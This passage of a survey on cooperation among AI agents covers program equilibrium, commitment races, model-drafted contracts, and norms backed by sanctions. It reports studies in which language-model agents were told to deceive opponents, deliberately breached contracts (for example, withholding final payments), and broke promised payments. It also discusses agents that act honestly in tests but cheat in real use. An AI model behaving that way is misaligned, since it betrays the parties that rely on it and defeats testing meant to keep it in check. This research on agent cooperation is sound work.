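They also worked out how eight programs would fare against each other and simulated populations in which the more successful ones spread. All the populations they sampled ended in full cooperation. Defectors could invade a population of unconditional cooperators, but none of the eight programs could do better against the proof-searching program than that program did against itself. The result depends partly on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. They derived all these outcomes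 mathematically because running the proof searches would take too much computing.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) took a more practical approach, in which programs run each other. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the resulting move. When two such programs play each other, they start a chain of simulations that ends when one copy cooperates outright. Each program in the chain then copies the move of the one it ran, so both players cooperate. Without ε, the simulations would never end. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average.

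Suppose that the haulier submits this program and the retailer submits one that cooperates with probability q. The haulier's program will cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the data swap, a firm gets 1, plus 2 if its partner cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. The retailer therefore expects

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is less than one half, this is highest when q = 1, and the retailer gets 2. If it always defects, it gets only 1 + 2ε, or 1.2 when ε is 0.1.

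The program resembles tit for tat, but it responds to its partner's simulated move instead of the partner's last one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it also works against programs that are too opaque to prove things about, such as large neural networks. In groups of three or more, however, the simulations may never end if ε is small. With three programs, each has to simulate two others, so every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which limits the depth of every branch of simulations. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't produce every outcome that text matching can.

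Two firms can choose different repairs and still cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that a simulating program and a proof-searching program cooperate with each other, and that this pair of programs is also an equilibrium.

### Lopsided deals, threats and races to commit

Conditional commitments can be unfair. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price is a conditional commitment, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. The players may also divide the gains unequally. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach with some set of strategies, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the data swap, that minimum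 is 1, because a firm can always defect.

Suppose the haulier's program defects half the time if the retailer's program always cooperates, and defects every time otherwise. If the retailer accepts this deal, the haulier gets 2 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2.5. The retailer gets 2 or 0, an average of 1. It would get no more by refusing, so accepting is a best reply. If the haulier's program defects only 49 per cent of the time, the haulier averages 2.49 and the retailer 1.02, so the retailer is strictly better off accepting.

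The haulier's program is a threat, since the retailer must either accept the bad deal or leave both firms with 1. Carrying out the threat would hurt the haulier too, so a human negotiator might back down. A program that nobody can change will carry it out, which makes the threat believable.

The retailer can make the same threat. Suppose each firm chooses between a program that insists on the 49 per cent deal and one that yields, meaning that it always cooperates. The haulier's payoff comes first:

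| | Retailer yields | Retailer insists |
|---|---|---|
| Haulier yields | 2, 2 | 1.02, 2.49 |
| Haulier insists | 2.49, 1.02 | 1, 1 |

If the haulier first publishes a program that insists, the retailer does best to yield. Each firm therefore wants to commit before the other, which creates a commitment race. If both rush to insist, they get 1 each. They may also commit before learning what the other side wants or can do.

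A firm can also use an early commitment to protect itself. Suppose the retailer first publishes a program that cooperates only if the haulier cooperates fully. The haulier then gets 2 by cooperating fully and at most 1 by insisting. If the haulier has already committed to insisting, the retailer loses only 0.02 by holding firm.

One proposed response to threats is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the consequences of the agents' choices that leaves no party worse off, whatever the agents choose. The parties don't have to agree on who should yield. For example, the firms could arrange that when two insisting programs meet, each sends the real file one time in ten. A clash would then give each firm 1.1 instead of 1.

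But a milder clash makes insisting more attractive. With the new payoffs, a firm gets 2.49 instead of 2 by insisting against a partner that yields, and 1.1 instead of 1.02 against one that insists. Both agents would therefore insist, and the firms would get 1.1 each when they might have had 2. The change is safe only if the agents keep choosing as though a clash were still worth 1. Each firm therefore has to instruct its agent to do so and prove to the other firm that it has. If the agents' programs are readable, the firms can check this.

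### Language models that read and write programs

Most work on program equilibrium has analysed programs written by people. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write the programs used in open-source games, where players submit programs that can read each other's code.

The reading test used 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had hidden telling names such as "tit for tat", and 84 per cent when they had scrambled every name in the code. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot. On the original code, it raised Mistral Small's score from 40 to 80 per cent.

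An agent in an open-source game would need to know more than whether the test counts a program as cooperative. A program that always cooperates and one that punishes defectors both count as cooperative, but the agent can defect without being punished only against the first.

For the writing test, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of the dilemma against each other. Each agent wrote ten programs, revising each time after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

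The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three types generally earned most against the cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other two. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection for higher payoffs, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. The plain payoff maximisers took over in a second game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour.

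The programs examined their opponent's code mostly in the first of the ten versions. In the dilemma, the agents soon dropped the code-reading parts and wrote simple strategies similar to tit for tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which can sustain cooperation even when agents can't read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies did not settle on cooperation.

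### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents that can't read each other's code may still know how similar they are. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues studied a game in which each program sees only a number measuring how much the two programs differ. A program can cooperate when the number is small and defect when it is large. If a firm switches to a cheating program, the number rises and the other program defects. Small differences in how the programs are written need not prevent cooperation, but somebody has to report the number honestly. Kundu and colleagues point out that the 2023 study left open how to measure it.

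Kundu and colleagues told language models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. An agent's move in the game can't change this score, so defecting does not trigger a punishment. The agent has a reason to cooperate only if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose. Suppose both agents plan to cooperate, and if one switches to defecting, the other also switches with probability b. Cooperating gives a payoff of 2. Defecting gives 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise, which averages 3 − 2b, so cooperating is better if b is greater than one half.

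Philosophers dispute this reasoning, which belongs to evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. Defecting does not cause the partner to defect, so the causal theory recommends defection however similar the agents are.

Six of the nine models never cooperated at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, completing the change between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

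Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models which test the score came from. Some tests were relevant, such as a set of decision theory problems, but two were just random die rolls and coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to meaningful ones. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 discounted the random scores, and they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100. A dishonest agent could presumably win the trust of such models with any high number labelled "similarity".

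The models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity scores from how often two models gave the same answers to moral dilemmas, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.73. It was only 1.02 when they used *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models often disagreed. They then had each model read its partner's answers and explanations on the same exam and estimate the similarity itself. The estimates were much higher than the actual agreement, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

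Kundu and colleagues use this evidence to rank the better versions of similarity second among the mechanisms in CoopEval, just above mediation. But they seem to compare payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games. Those versions scored about 0.72 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than repetition, mediation or contracting scored in the prisoner's dilemma, so similarity would rank fourth if all the mechanisms were compared on that game alone.

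### When the agent is a neural network

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. Many companies keep the weights secret, and even a partner who had them could not tell what the model would do by reading them. The partner can test the model instead, but an agent might behave honestly in tests and cheat in the real transaction.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this problem. If each party can change what its program does without changing what the other party observes, the equilibria are the same as in the original game, at least when nobody randomises between programs. So in the data swap, both firms defect. Tests can deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish them from the real transaction. Partial information can still help. In their simulations, cooperation generally increased as programs had more information about their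 opponents.

A language model could also write a short program to act for it, as in the open-source games. The partner would then have to understand only that program, but it would need proof that this is the program that will run. Attested hardware can provide such proof. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data even from the operator of the machine. It can prove cryptographically to outsiders which code it is running, through a process called remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites measurements in which this protection reduced the performance of Nvidia's Hopper chips by at most 7 per cent, so entire language models can run inside it.

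The proof can include a hash, a short fingerprint of the model. Two agents could then compare fingerprints without revealing their weights and cooperate only if they match. But this is exact matching again, and an update to either model would break the match. To be exact copies, the agents would also need the same instructions and surrounding software. More importantly, a fingerprint identifies a model without showing how it will behave. The retailer can use it to confirm that the haulier's agent is the one it tested last week, but those tests may have missed something.

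The hardware has weaknesses too. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected environments by timing the processor's cache, exploiting instructions the processor runs before it is known whether they are needed, and observing which parts of memory a program uses. The environment also controls only what happens inside it. If the haulier's staff can withhold the traffic records after the attested program has decided to send them, the program's decision does not commit the haulier to sharing them.

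Schlegel and Sun propose using the same hardware to let agents commit to forgetting. This could help in the data swap, where neither firm can check the other's file before sending its own. Economists call a similar problem Arrow's information paradox, in which a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it but already has it after the inspection. In the swap, for example, the retailer's agent could inspect the traffic records inside a protected environment that erases them unless the deal goes ahead. The haulier could then safely show the real records, because an agent that rejects the deal leaves without them. People can't credibly promise to forget, because nobody can verify that they have.

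In their model, forgetting works like a pill that a player can take once, in full view of the others, to erase chosen information. They suggest forgetting could also speed up bargaining, because parties that forget earlier offers can't hold out to build a reputation for toughness. These results are theoretical and depend on hardware that leaves no hidden copies of the erased information.

Even when the erasure works, the agent's answer can reveal information about the records. A refusal suggests that they were poor, and a longer report could disclose their contents. Schlegel and Sun suggest that several copies of a model could check each other's reasoning for such leaks. Erasure may also destroy evidence. If the retailer's agent finds that a file is worthless and erases it, the retailer may be unable to prove that the haulier tried to cheat.

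## Contracts that agents propose and sign

A firm that doesn't want to publish the program that chooses its agent's moves can use a contract instead, because the partner only needs to know what each side will pay in each case. The contracts in CoopEval covered a single move, but a deal to supply data or goods may run for months, and somebody has to draft it, divide the gain and handle unforeseen events.

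### Contracts in reinforcement learning

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, gave contracts to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. In Cleanup, one of their test games, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so selfish agents all go after the apples and the river stays dirty.

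Some earlier research let agents give away some of their reward whenever they liked, but such gifts cannot change a game's equilibria. Other earlier work let agents commit to an action, but no selfish agent would commit to cleaning while the others ate apples. A contract can require the agents that eat apples to pay the one that cleans.

In this design, a contract specifies a transfer between the agents for every combination of situation and actions, plus an optional transfer on signing. The transfers always sum to zero. One agent proposes the contract and any other can veto it. If all accept, the transfers change their rewards for the rest of the game. The agents cannot break the contract in the usual sense, because they can still take any action, including those that require them to transfer reward to others.

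Their simplest example has the payoffs of the data swap with 3 subtracted from each. The contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 1.5. In the data swap, this payment would make honesty the better choice whatever the partner does, as the contracts in CoopEval do. Both agents want to sign because without the contract they would end up with 1 each.

### The proposer's share

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every subgame perfect equilibrium of such a game maximises the agents' total reward if the agents can observe the whole game and the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. This is a stronger guarantee than CoopEval's theorem, under which universal defection remains an equilibrium.

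The proof relies on the proposer being self-interested. The other agents will refuse any contract that leaves them worse off than having none, so the proposer can get at most the total reward minus what the others would get by refusing. It therefore does best with a contract that makes the total as large as possible and gives the others only that amount.

In the data swap, the largest total payoff is 4, and the retailer gets 1 if it refuses. The haulier can propose a contract that penalises cheating and charges the retailer a signing fee of 1. Both then send real files, which gives the haulier 3 and the retailer 1. The retailer gains nothing by signing, but it does not refuse in any equilibrium. If it refused a fee of 1 but accepted anything lower, the haulier would have no best offer, because it could always ask for slightly more, such as 0.999 instead of 0.99.

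The contract is efficient but gives the whole gain to the proposer. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness could limit the size of transfers, though this might reduce the total payoff. Letting several agents propose contracts does not solve the problem. An agent could use its own contract to steer the game towards a situation where it would lose less by refusing the next one, and the total payoff might no longer be maximized.

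A contract must also identify who departed from the agreed behaviour, which in general requires a record of every agent's actions. A simpler contract is enough if the state of the game after each step shows who deviated.

### What the trained agents learned

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. They designed the form of the contract for each game, and the agents only had to settle on a number. In Cleanup, this number was the payment for each piece of waste removed. In another game, an ambulance was stuck behind slower cars approaching a merge, and it could pay them according to how far they stayed behind it.

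In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached full cooperation in groups of every size, while agents trained separately or allowed to make gifts did not. In larger groups playing Cleanup, ordinary training with contracts worked less well. Christoffersen and colleagues suspected that agents were judging contracts before they had learned to play well under them. So they first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then fixed how they played and taught them which contracts to propose and accept.

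In almost all the complex games, contracts trained with this method did at least as well as a single controller trained to run every agent for the common good. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the field was so large that they hardly competed for apples. Contracts sometimes beat the controller by a wide margin, but the controller was a weak standard in large groups because the number of joint actions it had to consider grew exponentially with the number of agents.

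These results are now mainly of historical interest because the agents could use only the contract terms that researchers built into their game. A 2023 project extended the approach to Minecraft, but its contracts still worked only by changing rewards. *FRP-38*, a project inspired by *Get It in Writing*, gave commitment devices to language-model agents. In CoopEval, the models wrote the payment terms themselves and achieved 80 per cent of the possible gains.

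### Why both sides have to sign

If firms could promise payments without each other's consent, a firm could cancel its partner's promises and buy itself a better deal. Suppose a lone cheat in the data swap earned 3.5 instead of 3. The haulier could promise to return anything the retailer pays it, which would make the retailer's promises worthless. It could also promise to pay 1.1 for a real file, and then cheat. The retailer would get 1.1 for honesty and 1 for cheating, so it would send the real file. The haulier would get 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4, compared with 2 from mutual honesty.

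The haulier can secure almost 2.5, whatever the retailer promises, by lowering the payment towards 1. The retailer can do the same. Mutual honesty yields only 4 in total, too little to give both firms almost 2.5, so one-sided promises cannot make mutual honesty stable. Such promises failed for the same reason in the prisoner's dilemma that Jackson and Wilkie analysed in 2005.

The failure depends on how much a firm gains by cheating. With the original payoff of 3, the same trick would earn the haulier slightly less than 2, so the haulier would have no reason to try it. One-sided promises can then work. For example, each firm could promise to pay 1.5 if it cheats an honest partner.

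Tewolde and colleagues describe two remedies from later work. Players can build up their promises in small steps, or a contract can take effect only when everyone has accepted it. A joint contract works because it can combine payments in both directions, all of which lapse if either firm refuses. If the haulier makes the offer, it can get 3 from mutual honesty and a signing fee, more than the 2.5 it could get by cheating. Both remedies still assume that the players can transfer something they both value. An object with sentimental value, for instance, may be worth little to anyone else.

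### Contracts drafted by language models

Language models can negotiate terms that nobody has built into a game. ARIA, a British public research funder, supported a short project on this by Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa. In an interview for ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that agents that don't trust each other can negotiate a useful contract, write it as a program and deploy it on a blockchain to enforce it. He gives no success rates, so his account shows that this can work but not how reliably.

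Marro says nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement. That can be true only of what the program controls, such as the payment, and not of the quality of the traffic records. He hopes to extend the work from two agents to as many as 1,000, and from contracts to entire protocols for working together.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* compared formal contracts with contracts in ordinary language. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it has left.

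The agents could promise to pay for each other's later steps but could break those promises. Without a contract, they failed to pay 32 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

For the formal contract, another language model acted as judge and turned the agents' agreement into a list of who would pay for which square. Both agents had to approve the list, and the game then made the payments automatically. An agent without enough chips to pay lost all its points. For the ordinary-language contract, the judge instead reread the negotiation on every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the next move.

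On boards that neither agent could cross alone, both agents reached the goal 79 per cent of the time with formal contracts, 61 per cent with no contracts and 46 per cent with contracts written in ordinary language.

The judge was highly accurate, so misreadings probably don't explain the gap. Both types of contract also covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the agents needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to make further deals to finish. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed only 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 under formal contracts. When they refused a deal, they cited the existing contract 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under formal contracts. They seem to have relied too heavily on a contract that did not cover everything they needed.

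This comparison used only 20 boards, and five of the six models played each board once. Each model played only against copies of itself, so the experiment does not show how a formal contract would work between agents from different developers.

The form of the contract also affected who gained. On boards that one agent could cross alone, that agent had the stronger bargaining position. But under contracts that assigned squares, the weaker agent's average reward rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger agent's did not change significantly. About half of these contracts gave both agents the same number of squares to pay for. The models may have failed to work out how a better contract could open a shorter route.

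A third type of contract let agents share the points they earned for finishing. In 39 per cent of cases on the uneven boards, the contract gave only one agent a share of the other's points. Stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it demands negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points. This is closer to what theory predicts for a powerful proposer, perhaps because points are easier to bargain over than routes.

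### When nobody enforces the contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested agreements that had no outside enforcement. A customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Ingredient prices vary, stock spoils and shipments go missing. Only the caterer can see these problems, and the two cannot renegotiate. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles.

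The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When nothing unexpected could happen, their contracts were often close to the best possible. But in one highly uncertain environment, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple bargaining program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better.

One weakness was that the models did not add fallback clauses unless prompted. Such a clause might reduce the next payment after a short delivery or let the caterer make up the shortfall later. In theory, these clauses can make a contract more valuable without making it harder to fulfil. When Sajja and colleagues prompted the models to include them, the contracts contained more clauses but were hardly any easier to fulfil.

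The researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts to study how they carried them out. The models' partner was a program that kept to the terms until it saw a breach. As customers, GPT-5.6 Sol agents broke the contract in 90 per cent of games, usually by withholding the final payment once they had received all the food. The caterer cannot retaliate after its last delivery, a problem that arises in any game with a known last round. As caterers, the three models broke the contract in 16 to 42 per cent of games.

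Breaches were common even when a careful agent had a 95 per cent chance of fulfilling the terms, so the difficulty of the contracts did not explain them. Adding fallback clauses did not solve the problem. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed about 94 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56 per cent of the caterers'.

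Instructions reduced breaches more. When Sajja and colleagues told agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents also earned less. A principal that profits from breaches has a reason to leave such instructions out, so its partner cannot assume they were given.

### Formal terms, values and an unforeseen event

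Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what the parties should do in every situation. It may not mention an event, or it may require something that the event has made impossible. Suppose the haulier and the retailer agree to swap files every week. A program checks whether the haulier's file covers 500 named roads and, if not, transfers 2 from the haulier to the retailer. Then a storm disables the sensors on 100 of the roads.

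The program detects the missing roads and makes the haulier compensate the retailer, so nobody has to interpret the contract. The haulier has done nothing wrong, but it might accept this risk when it signs. If sensors fail one week in ten, the penalties cost it an average of 0.2 a week, while it gains 1 from the swap. A more serious problem is that the haulier could invent figures for the missing roads. The file would then pass the check but be worse for the retailer than an honest file with gaps.

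The firms could have allowed late records to follow the next week, but only if they had foreseen the problem. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose that agents make commitments based on values instead. An agent would commit to the outcomes it cares about and to norms it will follow in a wide range of situations. The haulier's agent might commit to giving the retailer a truthful picture of traffic and warning it about anything that could distort its forecasts. After the storm, the agent would have to send records for the 400 working roads and mark the others as missing rather than invent figures, even though neither firm had mentioned storms.

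Edelman and colleagues argue that a general promise in plain language, such as "be helpful", gives an agent too little guidance. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an agent trying to be helpful could provide them, refuse, or explain the material without giving the answers. They want values to have a formal structure that records what a person considers when choosing and how different values relate. Agents could also ask whether each party could justify a proposed agreement to the other.

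Edelman and colleagues have not tested commitments of this kind, and they acknowledge that structured models of values are still mostly theoretical. They leave open how to guarantee cooperation, assess an agent's integrity and stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles.

False claims would be a problem in the data swap because only the haulier can see its sensors. If the retailer accepts the haulier's word for every failure, a dishonest haulier can report a storm each week, keep its records and still receive the forecasts, getting 3 each week instead of 2. A formal clause that excused sensor failures would have the same weakness if the haulier's word were enough. Weather reports or tamper-proof sensor logs would help under either approach.

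Value-based commitments could therefore cover more events than formal terms, but they do not make those events easier to verify. The catering experiment also suggests that better foresight would not prevent most breaches, since agents often broke terms they could have met. The designs discussed here differ in who can detect a breach and who can make the responsible party pay:

| Design | Who observes a breach | Who enforces payment |
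|---|---|---|
| Reward transfers (Christoffersen and colleagues) | The simulation, which records the game's states and actions | The simulation, by changing rewards |
| Contract on a blockchain (ARIA) | The program, using data on the blockchain | The program, using assets it controls |
| Formal board-game contract (*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*) | The game software | The game software |
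| Ordinary-language board-game contract (same study) | A judge model, which reads the negotiation | The game software, following the judge's decision |
| Catering contract (Sajja and colleagues) | The partner, who sees payments and deliveries | Nobody, though the partner can stop cooperating |
| Value-based commitment (Edelman and colleagues) | Not settled | Possibly an outside institution |

The two firms could combine formal and value-based terms. A program would check the files and make routine payments, while a judge model would decide whether an unexpected event excused a failure. The judge in the board game could see every move, but the one in the data swap would need evidence about the sensors from somebody other than the haulier. Both firms would also have to agree in advance to accept its mistakes.

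## Norms backed by sanctions

A contract binds only the agents that sign it. If agents sharing an online service sign a contract not to overload it, an agent that refuses to sign or arrives later can still do so. A norm applies to every member of a group, whether or not they agreed to it, and sanctions give members a reason to comply.

The public goods game from CoopEval shows how large a sanction has to be. A point in the pot returns 0.5 to each of the three agents, so an agent gains 0.5 by keeping its point, whatever the others do. Suppose the group has a norm of giving, and an agent that keeps its point can expect a fine of 0.6:

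| Other agents that give | Payoff for giving | Payoff for keeping, no fine | Payoff for keeping, with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With the fine, giving is the better choice in every row, and all three agents end with 1.5 instead of 1. Any expected fine above 0.5 has this effect.

Wrongful fines weaken the incentive to give. If enforcers fine a free-rider with probability q and an innocent agent with probability r, giving reduces an agent's expected fine by (q − r) × f, which must exceed 0.5 for giving to be the better choice. With q at 0.5, the fine f must be above 1 if enforcers never punish the innocent, but above 1.25 if r is 0.1. In the second case, agents that always give lose an average of at least 0.125 a round to wrongful fines.

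Software can sometimes make a violation impossible rather than punish it, for example by capping the number of requests an agent can send. Researchers on multi-agent systems call this regimentation. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) objects that regimentation limits the agents' autonomy and proposes that agents supervise and sanction each other. Regimentation also works only if the software can recognise a violation before it happens, and some violations become visible only as a pattern over time.

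### Who pays for the punishment

Suppose one of the three agents keeps its point, and an agent that fines it loses 0.2 points. In a single round, the punisher gets nothing in return, so a selfish agent will not punish. A free-rider that knows this has no reason to fear a fine.

Punishing can benefit the punisher if the game continues. A free-rider that starts giving adds 0.5 a round to each of the others, so the punisher recovers the 0.2 it gave up in the next round. But the third agent gains the same 0.5 without giving up anything, so each of the two would rather the other did the punishing, which creates a second social dilemma.

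The problem gets worse in larger groups. With thirty agents and a pot that still grows by half, each point contributed returns only 0.05 to each agent. Even if punishing still cost only 0.2, the punisher would need four rounds to recover it, while 28 others would benefit without sharing the cost.

A group could fine members that fail to punish, but somebody would have to spend resources on that as well. It could let punishers keep part of the fine, though they would then have a reason to accuse the innocent. It could also appoint a single enforcer, but each member would like the others to cover the enforcer's costs.

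### A public source of rules

Agents willing to punish must still agree on what to punish. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield focuses on this problem. She studies normativity, which Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes as the practice of classifying behaviour as "okay" or "not okay".

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Hadfield et al., 2020) separates two parts of a normative order. A classification scheme labels each action as punishable or not, and an enforcement scheme penalizes punishable actions. One authority can supply the classification while private individuals supply the enforcement. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules, and volunteers enforced them.

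A shared classification matters most when no single enforcer can deter a cheat. Suppose a trader gains 1 by sending a worthless file and loses 0.2 for each firm that then refuses to deal with it. Cheating is unprofitable only if at least six firms refuse. A firm that refuses alone loses business without deterring anyone, so it has reason to refuse only if it expects at least five others to do the same.

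However, if the file lacks 100 roads because a storm disabled the sensors, some firms may see fraud and others bad luck. With a public ruling, each firm knows how to classify the case and can expect the others to classify it the same way. CoopEval's reputation systems had no source of public rulings, and Tewolde suggested that they may have failed partly because the agents had no shared norm for interpreting the records.

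Even after a ruling, firms are tempted to leave the punishing to others. If ten firms refuse to deal with the cheat, any one of them could resume trading without making cheating profitable again. Each firm loses little when they coordinate, but it still needs a reason to accept that loss.

### Early experiments with learning agents

Köster and colleagues tested how rules affect agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents moved around a grid and collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, the poison reduced the value of every later berry to 1 point. Because of the delay, the agents had trouble discovering which kind had harmed them.

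In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others, who could hit it with a punishing beam. The agent using the beam lost 20 points and its target lost 35. If the target had broken the taboo, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Köster and colleagues solved the second dilemma with this bounty, although each rewarded punishment still reduced the group's total by 20 points.

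Agents did better with a taboo on the poisonous berry, because punishment came sooner than the poison's effects. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped them learn faster and more reliably to punish violations and comply, and it improved their results in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues had expected such "silly rules" to help by giving agents more practice at punishing, which they could then apply to the rule that mattered. Language models already have the concept of a rule, so they probably need less of this practice.

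In that experiment, the environment identified the offenders. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents worked out the rules for themselves. A public record showed every chance one agent had to punish another, what the second agent looked like at the time, and whether the first agent punished it. Each agent used the record to train a classifier that predicted what the group would punish. The agent received a small reward for punishing conduct that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

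Vinitsky and colleagues used two games. In one, agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by planting a single colour, but every agent preferred eating to planting. In the other, a river contained two kinds of pollution, and apples grew only if the agents concentrated on cleaning up one kind.

In both games, groups with the classifier earned more in total than groups of ordinary learning agents, even after subtracting the reward agents lost when punished. The improvement came from better-directed punishments, since punishments did not become rarer. In the cleaning game, Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves. These agents did better than ordinary ones but worse than those with the public record.

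The experiment supports the case for publishing sanctions, but its designers also gave the agents a motive to punish. An owner who cares only about their own agent's earnings would have reason to remove that motive and let other agents do the punishing. The second dilemma therefore remains for agents with different owners.

### Language models that can punish

Research on language models began with games in which agents could not punish each other. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, agents drew on a shared resource that could run out. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller models consistently exhausted it despite good intentions. In its own experiments, agents could also pay to punish or reward others.

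Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to its group's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, each agent had another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

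If all seven agents are in the same group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4 compared with giving them all. Six punishment tokens would remove 18, so free-riding becomes unprofitable if each of the other six agents spends one. If one of them doesn't, the penalty falls to 15, slightly less than the gain from free-riding. A single agent could spend all six tokens, but it would bear the whole cost.

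The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. The human figure for choosing sanctions comes from the final rounds.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
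| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Each agent would have earned 52 tokens a round if all had cooperated fully, and 40 if all had free-ridden. The ordinary models gave more than the reasoning models and almost never free-rode, while o1-mini gave little and gradually stopped giving. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found much the same contrast between Llama and o1-mini when they changed the game's settings and presented it as a story.

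People relied mainly on punishment, but every model preferred rewards. The most cooperative models hardly punished, so it is hard to tell whether the threat of punishment kept them giving or they would have given anyway. The agents also chose their own group, and models inclined to cooperate may have preferred the one with sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence.

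Punishment can also do more harm than good. With high reasoning, o3-mini contributed more than half its tokens but earned less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had given or punished. In this game, contributions increase the group's total and rewards leave it unchanged, so punishment must have caused the loss. This result comes from a single run, as does the result for o1-preview, another reasoning model in the study.

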